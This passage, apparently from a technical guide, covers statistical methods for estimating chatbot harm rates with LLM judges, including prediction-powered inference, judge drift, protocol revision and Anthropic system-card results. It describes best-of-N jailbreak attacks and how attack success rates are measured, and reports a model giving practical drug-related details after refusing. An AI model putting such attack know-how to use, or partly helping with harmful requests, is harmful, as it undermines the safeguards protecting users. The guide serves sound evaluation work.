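Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, corrects the judge's average directly, without estimating s and f. The judge labels every item and people label a random subset. The estimate is then

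θ̂ = judge's mean over all items + mean of (human label − judge's label) on the subset

In the example, the judge's mean is 2.88%. If people flag 10 of 1,000 responses and the judge flags 29 of the same 1,000, the human rate is 1.9 percentage points lower on that sample. Subtracting this difference from the judge's mean gives an estimate of 0.98%. Over many repetitions, the estimate averages out to the rate people would have found by labelling everything, however bad the judge is.

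An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance. When the judge has labelled so many items that its mean is practically exact, it is

Var = [θ(1 − s) + (1 − θ)f − (p − θ)²] / m

where m is the number of human labels. With 1,000 of them, the standard error is 0.45 points, compared with 0.31 for the human labels alone. Plain PPI does worse because it has to estimate how often the judge is wrong, and the judge is wrong about twice as often as the chatbot is harmful.

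A version called PPI++ solves this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

θ̂ = human mean + λ × (judge's mean over all items − judge's mean on the subset)

Here the judge's labels indicate whether the subset is typical. Suppose people flag 1.0% of the subset and the judge flags 3.5% of it, compared with 2.88% of all responses. The subset probably contains more harm than usual, so the estimate should be a little below 1.0%. To get it, multiply the 0.62-point difference between the judge's two rates by a weight and subtract the result from 1.0%. A weight of 1 gives plain PPI, and a weight of 0 leaves the human estimate unchanged. The best weight is the covariance between the human and judge labels divided by the variance of the judge's labels. In the example this is 0.31, which gives an estimate of 0.81% and lowers the standard error to 0.27 points.

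Chen and colleagues prove that plain PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. They also prove that when labels are yes or no, no method can do better than PPI++ with the best weight unless it makes further assumptions. In the example, the Rogan-Gladen standard error is 0.51 points. When the calibration set is a random subset, the Rogan-Gladen correction is equivalent to giving the judge a weight of 1/(s − f). In the example that weight is 1.14, which is even further from the best weight than plain PPI's.

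The evaluator must estimate the best weight from the same human labels, which is difficult when few of the labeled responses are harmful. If none are, the estimated weight is zero and the interval has zero width, the same failure as with the normal interval. Merad and colleagues suggest at least 50 human labels for the usual PPI interval, and bootstrap methods for smaller samples. At a harm rate of 1%, however, a random sample of 50 responses would include no harmful ones 61% of the time, and resampling it would not produce any. When the sample has no harmful responses, the evaluator should use a Wilson interval on the human labels.

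### When a judge saves labels

With the best weight and unlimited judge labels, m human labels give an estimate as precise as m/(1 − ρ²) human labels would alone, where ρ is the correlation between the human and judge labels. This table shows what different judges would add to 1,000 human labels if the true harm rate is 1% and every judge has 90% sensitivity.

| False positive rate | Best weight | Standard error, plain PPI | Standard error, best weight | Human labels needed for the same precision |
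|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.15 | 0.69 points | 0.29 points | 1,150 |
| 2% | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 1,380 |
| 1% | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 1,730 |
| 0.5% | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 2,360 |
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 5,240 |

Plain PPI beats human labels alone only when the judge's errors are rarer than the harm, or very nearly so. The weighted version always helps in theory, but with a judge that has a 5% false positive rate, it saves so few human labels that it may not be worth setting up.

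Judges help much more when harms are common. On a set of hard prompts where half of the responses are harmful, the judge with a 2% false positive rate would make an estimate from 1,000 human labels about as precise as one from 4,500 human labels alone. Lee and colleagues find a similar pattern for the Rogan-Gladen correction. If a judge is right 90% of the time on both harmful and harmless responses, the corrected estimate is more precise than the human labels alone only when the harm rate is between 17% and 83%. At a harm rate of 1%, the judge would have to be right slightly more than 99% of the time for the correction to improve precision.

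*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The table fits this result, since the savings exceed half only in the last two rows, where the judge's error rate is lower than the chatbot's harm rate.

#### The R-Judge case study

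GLIDE is a software library for PPI, and Merad and colleagues tested it on R-Judge, a set of 568 records of AI agents working with users. Experts had labelled 52.5% of the records unsafe, while the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged 65.5%. According to GLIDE's *Case Study*, the correlation between the two sets of labels was 0.59.

The researchers hid all but 100 of the expert labels, estimated the unsafe rate, and repeated this 1,000 times with a different 100 visible each time. Intervals based only on the judge almost always missed the true rate. The three PPI methods reached their stated coverage, and their 90% intervals were 16% to 20% narrower than intervals from the 100 expert labels alone. Matching that precision without the judge would take between 143 and 157 expert labels. The best method divided the records into five types of application, such as finance and programming, and sampled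 each separately. Sampling more records where the judge was less confident did no better.

These savings would almost disappear for a rare harm. The published averages and correlation imply that the judge caught about 92% of unsafe records and wrongly flagged about 36% of safe ones. If it made errors at the same rates where only 1% of records were unsafe, it would report an unsafe rate of about 37%, and combining its labels with 100 expert labels would give an estimate about as precise as 101 expert labels alone.

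GLIDE can also monitor a harm rate over time. If an evaluator calculates a new 95% interval every week and raises an alarm whenever the whole interval is above a limit, a system with a harm rate exactly at the limit has a 73% chance of triggering at least one alarm within a year. GLIDE instead uses a confidence sequence, a series of bounds designed to stay valid however often the evaluator checks. The bounds apply to the average harm rate since monitoring began, so they respond slowly to a new problem after a long safe period. Averaging only recent batches makes them respond faster.

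### Using the judge to choose what people label

PPI typically uses the judge after people have labelled a random subset. The evaluator can also use the judge beforehand to choose which responses people label. Much of the gain from the two approaches overlaps.

In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues separated these gains using human judgments of which of two answers is better and of whether cited evidence supports an answer. On the preference data, correcting the estimate with the judge's scores cut the squared error by 4% to 38% when the researchers had not used those scores to choose the sample. They then sorted the answers into ten strata by score and sampled each in proportion to its size. With this sampling, the best possible linear correction cut the error by only another 1% to 5% across all the data, because answers in the same stratum have similar scores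 and the scores therefore add little information about them. Estimating a separate correction for each stratum in the preference data raised the error by 3% to 9%, because each stratum had too few labels.

More elaborate ways of choosing items often did no better than sampling within these simple strata. One method that picks individual answers beat its own random-sampling version for 18 of 19 question-answering systems, but beat proportional sampling within strata for only 4.

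More accurate estimates for individual systems also don't guarantee a better ranking. With 250 labels per system, giving more labels to strata where the judge was less certain reduced the error for 13 of the 19 systems. But the evaluator would have picked the best system less often than with proportional sampling (97.2% of the time rather than 99.1%). An evaluator who wants to choose the safest of several chatbots should therefore test how often the sampling method picks the right one.

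For a rare harm, the choice of items matters much more than it did in these experiments. In the running example, 31% of flagged responses and 0.1% of unflagged ones are harmful. If the evaluator uses the judge's verdicts as strata, 1,000 human labels give these standard errors:

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Random subset, Rogan-Gladen correction | 0.51 points |
| Random subset, plain PPI | 0.45 |
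| Random subset, human labels only | 0.31 |
| Random subset, PPI with the best weight | 0.27 |
| Verdict strata, labels in proportion to size | 0.27 |
| Verdict strata, 300 flagged and 700 unflagged | 0.14 |

Sampling the two strata in proportion to their size is exactly as precise as PPI with the best weight. The best split of labels between the strata is twice as precise, equivalent to about 5,000 random human labels. PPI adds no precision once the evaluator has stratified by verdict, because the judge gives every response in a stratum the same label. The interval still needs the precautions described earlier for stratified samples.

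### A calibration set from another population

People often reuse an old calibration set or build one from hard prompts. Merad and colleagues say that the most common violation of PPI's assumptions is a mismatch between the human-labelled items and the rest, typically because the human labels are older.

This problem affects the two corrections differently. PPI assumes that the average difference between human and judge labels is the same in both populations, while Rogan-Gladen assumes only that s and f are the same. Suppose half of the responses in the calibration set are harmful, and the judge still has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. The judge then labels 46% of the calibration set harmful instead of 50%, so PPI adds 4 points to its 2.88% and estimates a harm rate of 6.9%. Rogan-Gladen still gives 1%. Lee and colleagues found the same contrast in simulations.

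Rogan-Gladen's apparent advantage here depends on the judge having the same false positive rate on hard prompts and in ordinary traffic, which is unlikely. A judge is more likely to wrongly flag a harmless answer about poisons than a harmless recipe. If it wrongly flags 8% of harmless responses to hard prompts and 2% of those in traffic, the corrected harm rate for traffic is about −6%. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the judge's errors separately for different kinds of response, such as short and long ones, and combining the results. This works only if the evaluator knows which features affect the judge. Drawing the calibration set at random from the traffic being measured avoids the problem.

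Safety tests also expose judges to unusual text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that attacks, differences between models and harder topics made judges barely better than chance on average. False positives especially inflated the apparent success of best-of-N attacks, which send many variations of a request and succeed if any of them works. If a judge has an independent 2% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless response, an attack with 50 attempts has a 64% chance of appearing to succeed against a perfectly safe chatbot.

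### Errors that differ between the systems under test

A judge's overall strictness has little effect on the measured difference between two chatbots' harm rates, but only if the judge has the same error rates on both. Suppose two chatbots each have a true harm rate of 1%, and the judge catches 90% of harmful responses from both. It wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses from the first but only 1% from the second, perhaps because the second refuses more briefly. The reported harm rates are then 2.88% and 1.89%. If the evaluator corrects both using the judge's error rates on the first chatbot, the estimates become 1.0% and −0.1%, and the false difference grows from 0.99 percentage points to about 1.13.

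Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case in which a judge reversed the ranking of two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates put it 33.0 points behind, with an interval from 19.4 to 49.3. PPI++ with separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7 that missed the true difference. The judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers, and no correction can add information that the judge's labels lack.

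Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate for each model, and the difference between them, s − f (Youden's J). A large gap in J between models suggests that they shouldn't share a correction. But this check is too weak for rare harms. In the example with two chatbots, J is 0.88 for one and 0.89 for the other, yet that small gap creates the whole apparent difference in harm. The evaluator should compare the false positive rates directly. Detecting a difference between 2% and 1% would take about 2,300 harmless responses from each chatbot, so it is usually more practical to estimate each chatbot's harm rate from human labels of its own responses and use the judge only to make those estimates more precise.

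### Panels of judges

As with human annotators, a majority vote among judges removes false positives only if the judges make different mistakes. With three judges like the one in the example, the harm rate measured by majority vote is 1.1% if their errors are independent, but about 2.0% if half of each judge's false positives are responses that all three wrongly flag as harmful.

Model judges share many of their mistakes. Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another, and compared their answers with the majority answer from 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the design effect formula for clustered responses, the nine judges therefore gave about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges like them could not raise that number above about 2.6. The panel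 was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, and unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time. More complex ways of combining the votes, including the Dawid–Skene method, closed at most 11% of the gap between the real and simulated panels.

These were not harm labels, and Messing found that judges disagreed substantially about borderline harmful responses, so a second judge can still help find disputed cases. But agreement between judges does not show that they are right. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that asking the same judge repeatedly also adds little, because its errors are correlated.

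If the evaluator has several judges and some human labels, prediction-powered inference (PPI) can weight each judge separately instead of counting all judges equally. A judge that repeats another's mistakes gets little weight. The weights become harder to estimate as the number of judges grows, especially when the human labels include few harmful responses.

Improving one judge may be a better use of time than adding others. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of instructing judges on four tests, including HarmBench. Giving the judge a single set of scoring rules worked best, and cut its average distance from expert scores by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline judges. Breaking the rules into separate criteria or having software optimise the instructions generally did worse. Average distance from expert scores is not enough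 to choose a judge for measuring a harm rate, because a judge that is slightly closer to the experts overall may still have more false positives.

### Judges that change after an update

A new version of a judge may have a different false positive rate even if it is more capable. If f goes from 2% to 3%, the reported harm rate in the example rises from 2.88% to 3.87%, even though the chatbot has not changed.

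Updates shift judges in unpredictable directions. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared old and new versions of judges that scored essays. Updating Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 shifted the judge's severity by 45 points. Updating 4.5 to 4.6 shifted it by 133 points the other way, about two thirds of a grading step on each of five criteria. Agreement with human scores also changed clearly in four of the five updates tested, sometimes improving and sometimes worsening.

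Simply adjusting for a judge's strictness will not always correct its scores. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), replacing Mistral Small 3.1 with 3.2 as the judge resulted in 93% of proposals getting the same score, so the new scores could barely distinguish them.

Using a fixed version name for the judge model is sensible but may not be enough to keep its judgments stable. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment run in May 2026 and again in June with the same dated version of GPT-4o as the judge. An effect that appeared in all eight May runs was exactly zero in all eight June runs. The paper attributes this to an unannounced update. A technical fault could also produce eight exact zeros, although the researchers checked that the procedure and the model's address were the same.

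The evaluator can detect such changes by keeping a fixed set of human-labeled responses and having the judge label them again in every round. The set needs many harmless responses as well as harmful ones. If f rises by one percentage point, the judge will flag about 10 more of 990 harmless responses. Ten changes would all go in the same direction by chance only about 0.2% of the time. After a deliberate update to the judge, the new version can label the same set, and the evaluator can recalculate the correction without new human labels, provided those responses still resemble the ones being measured.

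## Changing the measurement between rounds and comparing results

Besides updating the judge, an evaluator might clarify the instructions, improve the sample or add an annotator between rounds. These changes can make a harm rate more accurate, but they also change what it measures. OpenAI has warned that its later figures on users in distress may not be comparable with the first ones.

Suppose a developer measures a harm rate of 2.0% for model A, then rewrites its labelling instructions and measures 3.0% for model B. Model B appears 50% more harmful. But when annotators relabel model A's saved responses under the new instructions, model A's rate rises to 2.8%. Of the 1.0-point increase, 0.8 points come from the new instructions and 0.2 from the difference between the models.

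### Linking the old protocol to the new one

1. Save every prompt, response and individual label from the old round, with the model version, its settings and the instructions.
2. Relabel the old responses under the new protocol. Shuffle them together with the new model's responses, so that labellers don't know which model wrote what. Pinterest relabels stored samples for a similar purpose.
3. If the prompts are changing too, run the new model on both the old set and the new one. Do the same with the old model if it is still available.
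4. Publish the old rate, the relabelled old rate and the new rate together.

The effect of the new protocol and the difference between the models each need an interval. Suppose each model gave 5,000 responses. Model A had 100 harmful responses under the old instructions and 140 under the new ones, because annotators relabeled 50 responses as harmful and 10 as harmless. The standard error for this paired comparison is 0.15 points, so the 95% interval for the protocol's effect runs from 0.5 to 1.1 points. Under the new instructions, model B's rate is 0.2 points higher than model A's. If the two models answered different prompts, the standard error of that difference is 0.34 points, and its interval runs from −0.5 to 0.9. The new protocol clearly raised the rate, but model B may be no worse than model A.

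The developer could instead relabel only a sample, taking all 100 responses labelled harmful under the old instructions and a random 1,000 of the other 4,900, and counting each of those 1,000 as 4.9 responses. This takes about a fifth as many labels as relabelling all 5,000, but roughly doubles the standard error of the protocol's estimated effect.

The split between protocol and model can depend on whose responses the annotators relabel. Suppose they also label model B's responses under the old instructions:

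| | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Model B | 2.4% | 3.0% |

Model B is worse by 0.4 points under the old instructions and by 0.2 under the new ones, and neither figure is wrong. A new protocol often affects some models more than others. Zhang's rewordings, for example, moved DeepSeek V3's rate far more than GPT-4.1's. It is best to publish both models' rates under both sets of instructions.

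For the same reason, the developer shouldn't convert older results with a formula. If an earlier model scored 0.5% under the old instructions, adding 0.8 points gives 1.3%, while multiplying by 1.4 (the ratio of 2.8% to 2.0%) gives 0.7%. Adding would be right if the new instructions lead annotators to flag a fixed share of harmless responses from any model, while multiplying would be right if they raise the measured harm rate by 40% for every model. The developer can only find out which is closer by relabelling the earlier model's responses.

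Links also become less precise when an evaluator chains them. After four revisions, if each link has a standard error of 0.15 points, the chained link between the first protocol and the fifth has a standard error of about 0.30 points. Relabelling the oldest responses directly under the newest protocol avoids this buildup.

If the annotators and the instructions both change, relabelling measures the combined effect of the two changes. To separate them, the new annotators can first label some of the old responses using the old instructions. If they find a harm rate of 2.3% where the previous annotators found 2.0%, about 0.3 points of the 0.8-point difference comes from the change of annotators.

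Results on new prompts are harder to link to earlier results, because saved responses only cover the old prompts. Suppose model B's rate is 3.0% on the old prompts and 4.5% on the new ones. The change of prompts added 1.5 points for model B, but it might have added more or less for model A. The developer can't measure that difference if it has already retired model A, so it should run new prompts on the current model before retiring it.

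### Revising without steering the result

An evaluator who is free to change the protocol can, even without meaning to, keep changing it until the rate looks right. Suppose ten equally defensible wordings of a judge's instructions produce rates with a mean of 2.0% and a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. An evaluator who tries all ten and keeps the lowest rate will report about 1.5% on average. The confidence interval won't reveal this bias, because it is calculated as if the wording had been fixed in advance.

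Stopping once the result is favorable has a similar effect. If each revision of the measurement has an independent 20% chance of bringing the rate under a release limit by luck, an evaluator who keeps revising has a 67% chance of getting a rate under the limit within five attempts.

The remedy is to decide in advance when to stop revising, using a condition that doesn't depend on the harm rate. For example, the evaluator could stop once annotators reach 80% agreement on positives in a fresh set of suspicious responses and catch at least 45 of 50 harmful responses chosen by experts, or after four versions. If the fourth version falls short, the evaluator should publish the results it achieved instead of writing a fifth.

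Only fresh, held-out responses give a fair test of each version of the labeling instructions. If a revision raises agreement on positives from 60% to 90% on the responses that prompted it, but only to 70% on held-out responses, the expected agreement in the next round is 70%. A held-out set becomes less reliable once people have seen its difficult cases, because they start to write rules for those cases.

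A version log should record what changed, when and why, and the harm rate on the same responses before and after the change. It should also include abandoned versions, so that readers can tell how many attempts preceded the published one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report released with the model in September, for example, lists five changes since the previous report to an automated test of resistance to cyber misuse. Anthropic improved the isolation and auditing of the test environment, removed two tasks, added seven, upgraded one of the graders and fixed the number of runs at eight per model. It then reran the test on three older models, so the results for all four models are comparable, but the separate effect of each change remains unknown.

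The evaluator should report how much the rate varies across other reasonable protocols. For example, two judges, two definitions and two ways of combining labels make eight configurations, and a result might read "2.8% under the main protocol, and 2.1% to 3.9% across all eight". This range is not a confidence interval, and it depends on which alternatives the evaluator includes, so the evaluator should also fix the list in advance. Reporting results for every configuration is especially informative when comparing models. If model B is worse than model A in all eight, the ranking is much more secure than either rate, but if B is worse in only five, the ranking depends on the choice of protocol.

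### When two attack success rates are comparable

Comparisons can fail even when nobody has revised the measurement, because two studies, or two halves of one study, may measure different quantities under the same name. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine this problem for attack success rates in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. An attack success rate is a harm rate whose population is a set of harmful requests, and it is the share of those requests for which someone trying to get round a model's safeguards succeeds.

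They argue that such rates are only estimates of some underlying probability, and that comparing them is meaningful if two conditions hold:

- **Conceptual coherence.** The underlying probabilities must be worth comparing. This requires a clear statement of what counts as success, which requests the rate covers, and what the attacker can do, including how many tries they get.
- **Measurement validity.** Each rate must measure its own probability accurately, which depends on the prompts and the judge.

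One example is a published study that compared two attack methods on the model Llama 2 13B Chat. The study reported success rates of 89% and 31% and concluded that the first method was more effective. The researchers had collected 392 responses to each request for the first method, used a scoring model to select the most harmful-looking one, and counted a success if the judge marked it as harmful. For the second method, they collected only one response to each request. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

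The figures therefore can't show which method is better. If the method with 392 tries had done worse than its rival did with one, it would clearly be weaker.

The average rate of harmful responses per try is not enough to correct for the number of tries. Suppose two models both respond harmfully 20% of the time. The first always responds harmfully to the same fifth of requests, so the share of requests that get at least one harmful response is still 20% after 49 tries. The second has a 20% chance of responding harmfully on each try at any request, so after 49 tries that share is almost 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this difference in Llama 2. Across most settings, the share with one try stayed at about 20%, while the share with 49 tries rose as the settings made responses more random.

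#### Prompts and judges

The requests can also make a rate invalid. Without any attack, models complied with 31% to 52% of a widely used set of 160 supposedly harmful requests. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of these requests were innocent, such as a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests about political activities, one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A high rate on this set is therefore weak evidence about whether a model is safe.

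Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of judge error in which two models both truly fail 50% of the time. The judge labels 80% of each model's responses correctly, yet the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. These figures imply that it flags 90% of the harmful responses and 30% of the harmless ones from the first model, compared with 76% and 16% from the second. A judge can therefore be equally accurate on two models and still bias the comparison between them. Like Fiedler, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model, and they add that the error rates also need to be checked for each attack method.

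They note that many of these problems are impossible to fix afterwards unless the researchers kept very detailed records. The records for their own case study were insufficient, so they had to run new experiments. Their conditions don't apply to testing that only looks for examples of failure, since a single harmful response proves that a model can produce one.

### Anthropic's harmless-response rates

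Anthropic's system cards show how one measure changes over successive revisions. With most new models, the company publishes a harmless-response rate, the share of responses to harmful requests that don't help with the requested harm. Subtracting this rate from 100% gives a harm rate on a test set, not in ordinary use.

| Card | Harmless responses | Earlier model in the same card | Known features of the test |
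|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 | 98.76% (± 0.29) | Opus 4: 97.27% (± 0.43) | English only, extra policy areas, some new prompts |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 97.84% | Opus 4.6: about 99.2% | New category for illegal substances, other categories split or merged |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026, without a system prompt | 94.67% (± 0.73) | Opus 5: 96.34% (± 0.16) | 16 policy areas, seven languages |
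| Claude Fable 5.1, on claude.ai | 99.53% (± 0.08) | Opus 5: 98.54% (± 0.14) | As above, with the website's system prompt |

The Opus 4.1 figures come from Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), and the Mythos Preview figures come from *Section 8*, an online summary of that model's card.

The failure rate rises from 1.24% in the first row to 5.33% in the third, but the languages, categories and prompts all changed too, so the rise doesn't mean Anthropic's models became more than four times as harmful. Adding a single category can have a large effect. If a model fails on 1% of requests in each of 15 equally sized categories, adding another of the same size where it fails on 20% raises its overall failure rate from 1% to 2.2%.

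Comparing scores within a card is safer than comparing them across cards. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic notes that older models' scores differ from those in earlier cards because of "routine evaluation updates". The updated scores let readers compare the models in the table, but Anthropic doesn't say there what the updates were or how much they changed the scores. Publishing the old and new scores side by side would show the size of the change.

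#### Saturation and harder tests

By late 2025 the test had the opposite problem of being saturated, meaning that nearly every response passed and the test could barely distinguish a good model from a better one. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 99.78%, or about one failure in 450 responses. Detecting a cut in the failure rate from 0.22% to 0.11% would take about 21,000 responses from each model, compared with about 200 to detect a cut from 20% to 10% on a harder test.

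In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic added a separate group of "experimental, higher-difficulty evaluations". In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on that card, Mowshowitz argues that when a model passes every test for a property, either people should accept that it has the property or the tests weren't good enough. For harm rates, a third possibility is that the model is safe on the requests in the test but unsafe on others. A perfect score is therefore good evidence only about the kind of requests tested.

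Anthropic was right to keep its harder prompts separate from the old ones. Mixing them would lower the score and make a new model look worse than its predecessors. The developer should run several older models on the harder test for comparison, and keep running the old test. A saturated test can't show much improvement, but a drop from 99.8% to 98% would still be an obvious warning.

#### What the Fable 5.1 results show

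Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 had the lowest harmless-response rate of the five models in its card. With the system prompt from claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer website, it came within 0.01 points of the best. Its failure rate was 11 times higher without that prompt, so its ranking depends on which product a reader cares about. Neither result includes the effect of Anthropic's other production safeguards, such as real-time monitoring.

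Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 without a system prompt comes from requests about illegal substances. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical details. For example, it would withhold a dose but explain how to make an injection safer. Anthropic says that its grading is deliberately conservative and that many of the flagged responses discouraged drug use. In the earlier example about medical advice, the evaluator decided to count such safety information as harmless. The same decision here would shrink the gap, but it is unclear by how much. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports another slight drop relative to Opus 5, again mostly on illegal substances.

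Some of the gap could also be grader error, if Fable 5.1 combines refusals with safety advice more often than Opus 5 does. Expert labels on a random sample of both models' responses would settle this.

The same card has a new test of influence operations, in which a simulated user tries to get help over a whole conversation. It has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each, and partial help now counts as harmful. Because both the scenarios and the grading criteria are new, a change from earlier scores could come from either. Regrading the old conversations under the new criteria would separate the two effects. The 160 conversations are also clustered by scenario, so with a correlation of 0.3 within scenarios, they would give about as much precision as 43 independent ones.

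#### What the error bars could mean

Anthropic published the Opus 4.1 and Fable 5.1 results without the number of prompts, the identity of the grader or an explanation of the ±, and it refers readers to earlier cards for most of its methods. For both Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, the ± is consistent with about 1,450 independent responses if it is one standard error, or about 5,500 if it is half the width of a 95% interval.

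The overall ± for each of these two models also matches a calculation that treats the model's standard and extended thinking modes as independent samples. If both modes answered the same prompts, they probably failed on some of the same ones, which would make the true uncertainty larger.

Without a system prompt, the ± figure for Fable 5.1 is 4.6 times as large as Opus 5's. Fable 5.1's higher failure rate explains only a factor of 1.2. Either Fable 5.1 was scored on roughly a fifteenth as many responses, or Anthropic calculated the two figures differently. Still, the 1.67-point gap between the models is probably not due to sampling error. Its 95% interval is 0.9 to 2.4 points if the ± figures are 95% intervals, and 0.2 to 3.1 points if they are standard errors.

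In the child safety results, Fable 5.1's score of 99.90% (± 0.15) implies a range that ends at 100.05%, which is impossible, and several scores of 100% have no ±. Both problems are typical of the normal interval near 100%. Reporting Wilson intervals with the counts would avoid them.

### What a published harm rate should state

- The population, the unit counted and the dates
- How the evaluator chose the items, with any weights, and which parts of the population the sample could not reach
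- The model version, system prompt and settings, and the number of responses per prompt
- The full definition of harm, with its version number
- Who or what labelled the items, how many labels each item got, and the rule for combining them
- The labellers' sensitivity and false positive rate for each system, with the counts behind them
- The number of harmful items and the total, with a 95% interval, the method used, and the sources of variation it covers
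- Every change since the last round, with the old and new rates for the same responses
- The range of rates under other reasonable protocols, including any the evaluator tried and dropped
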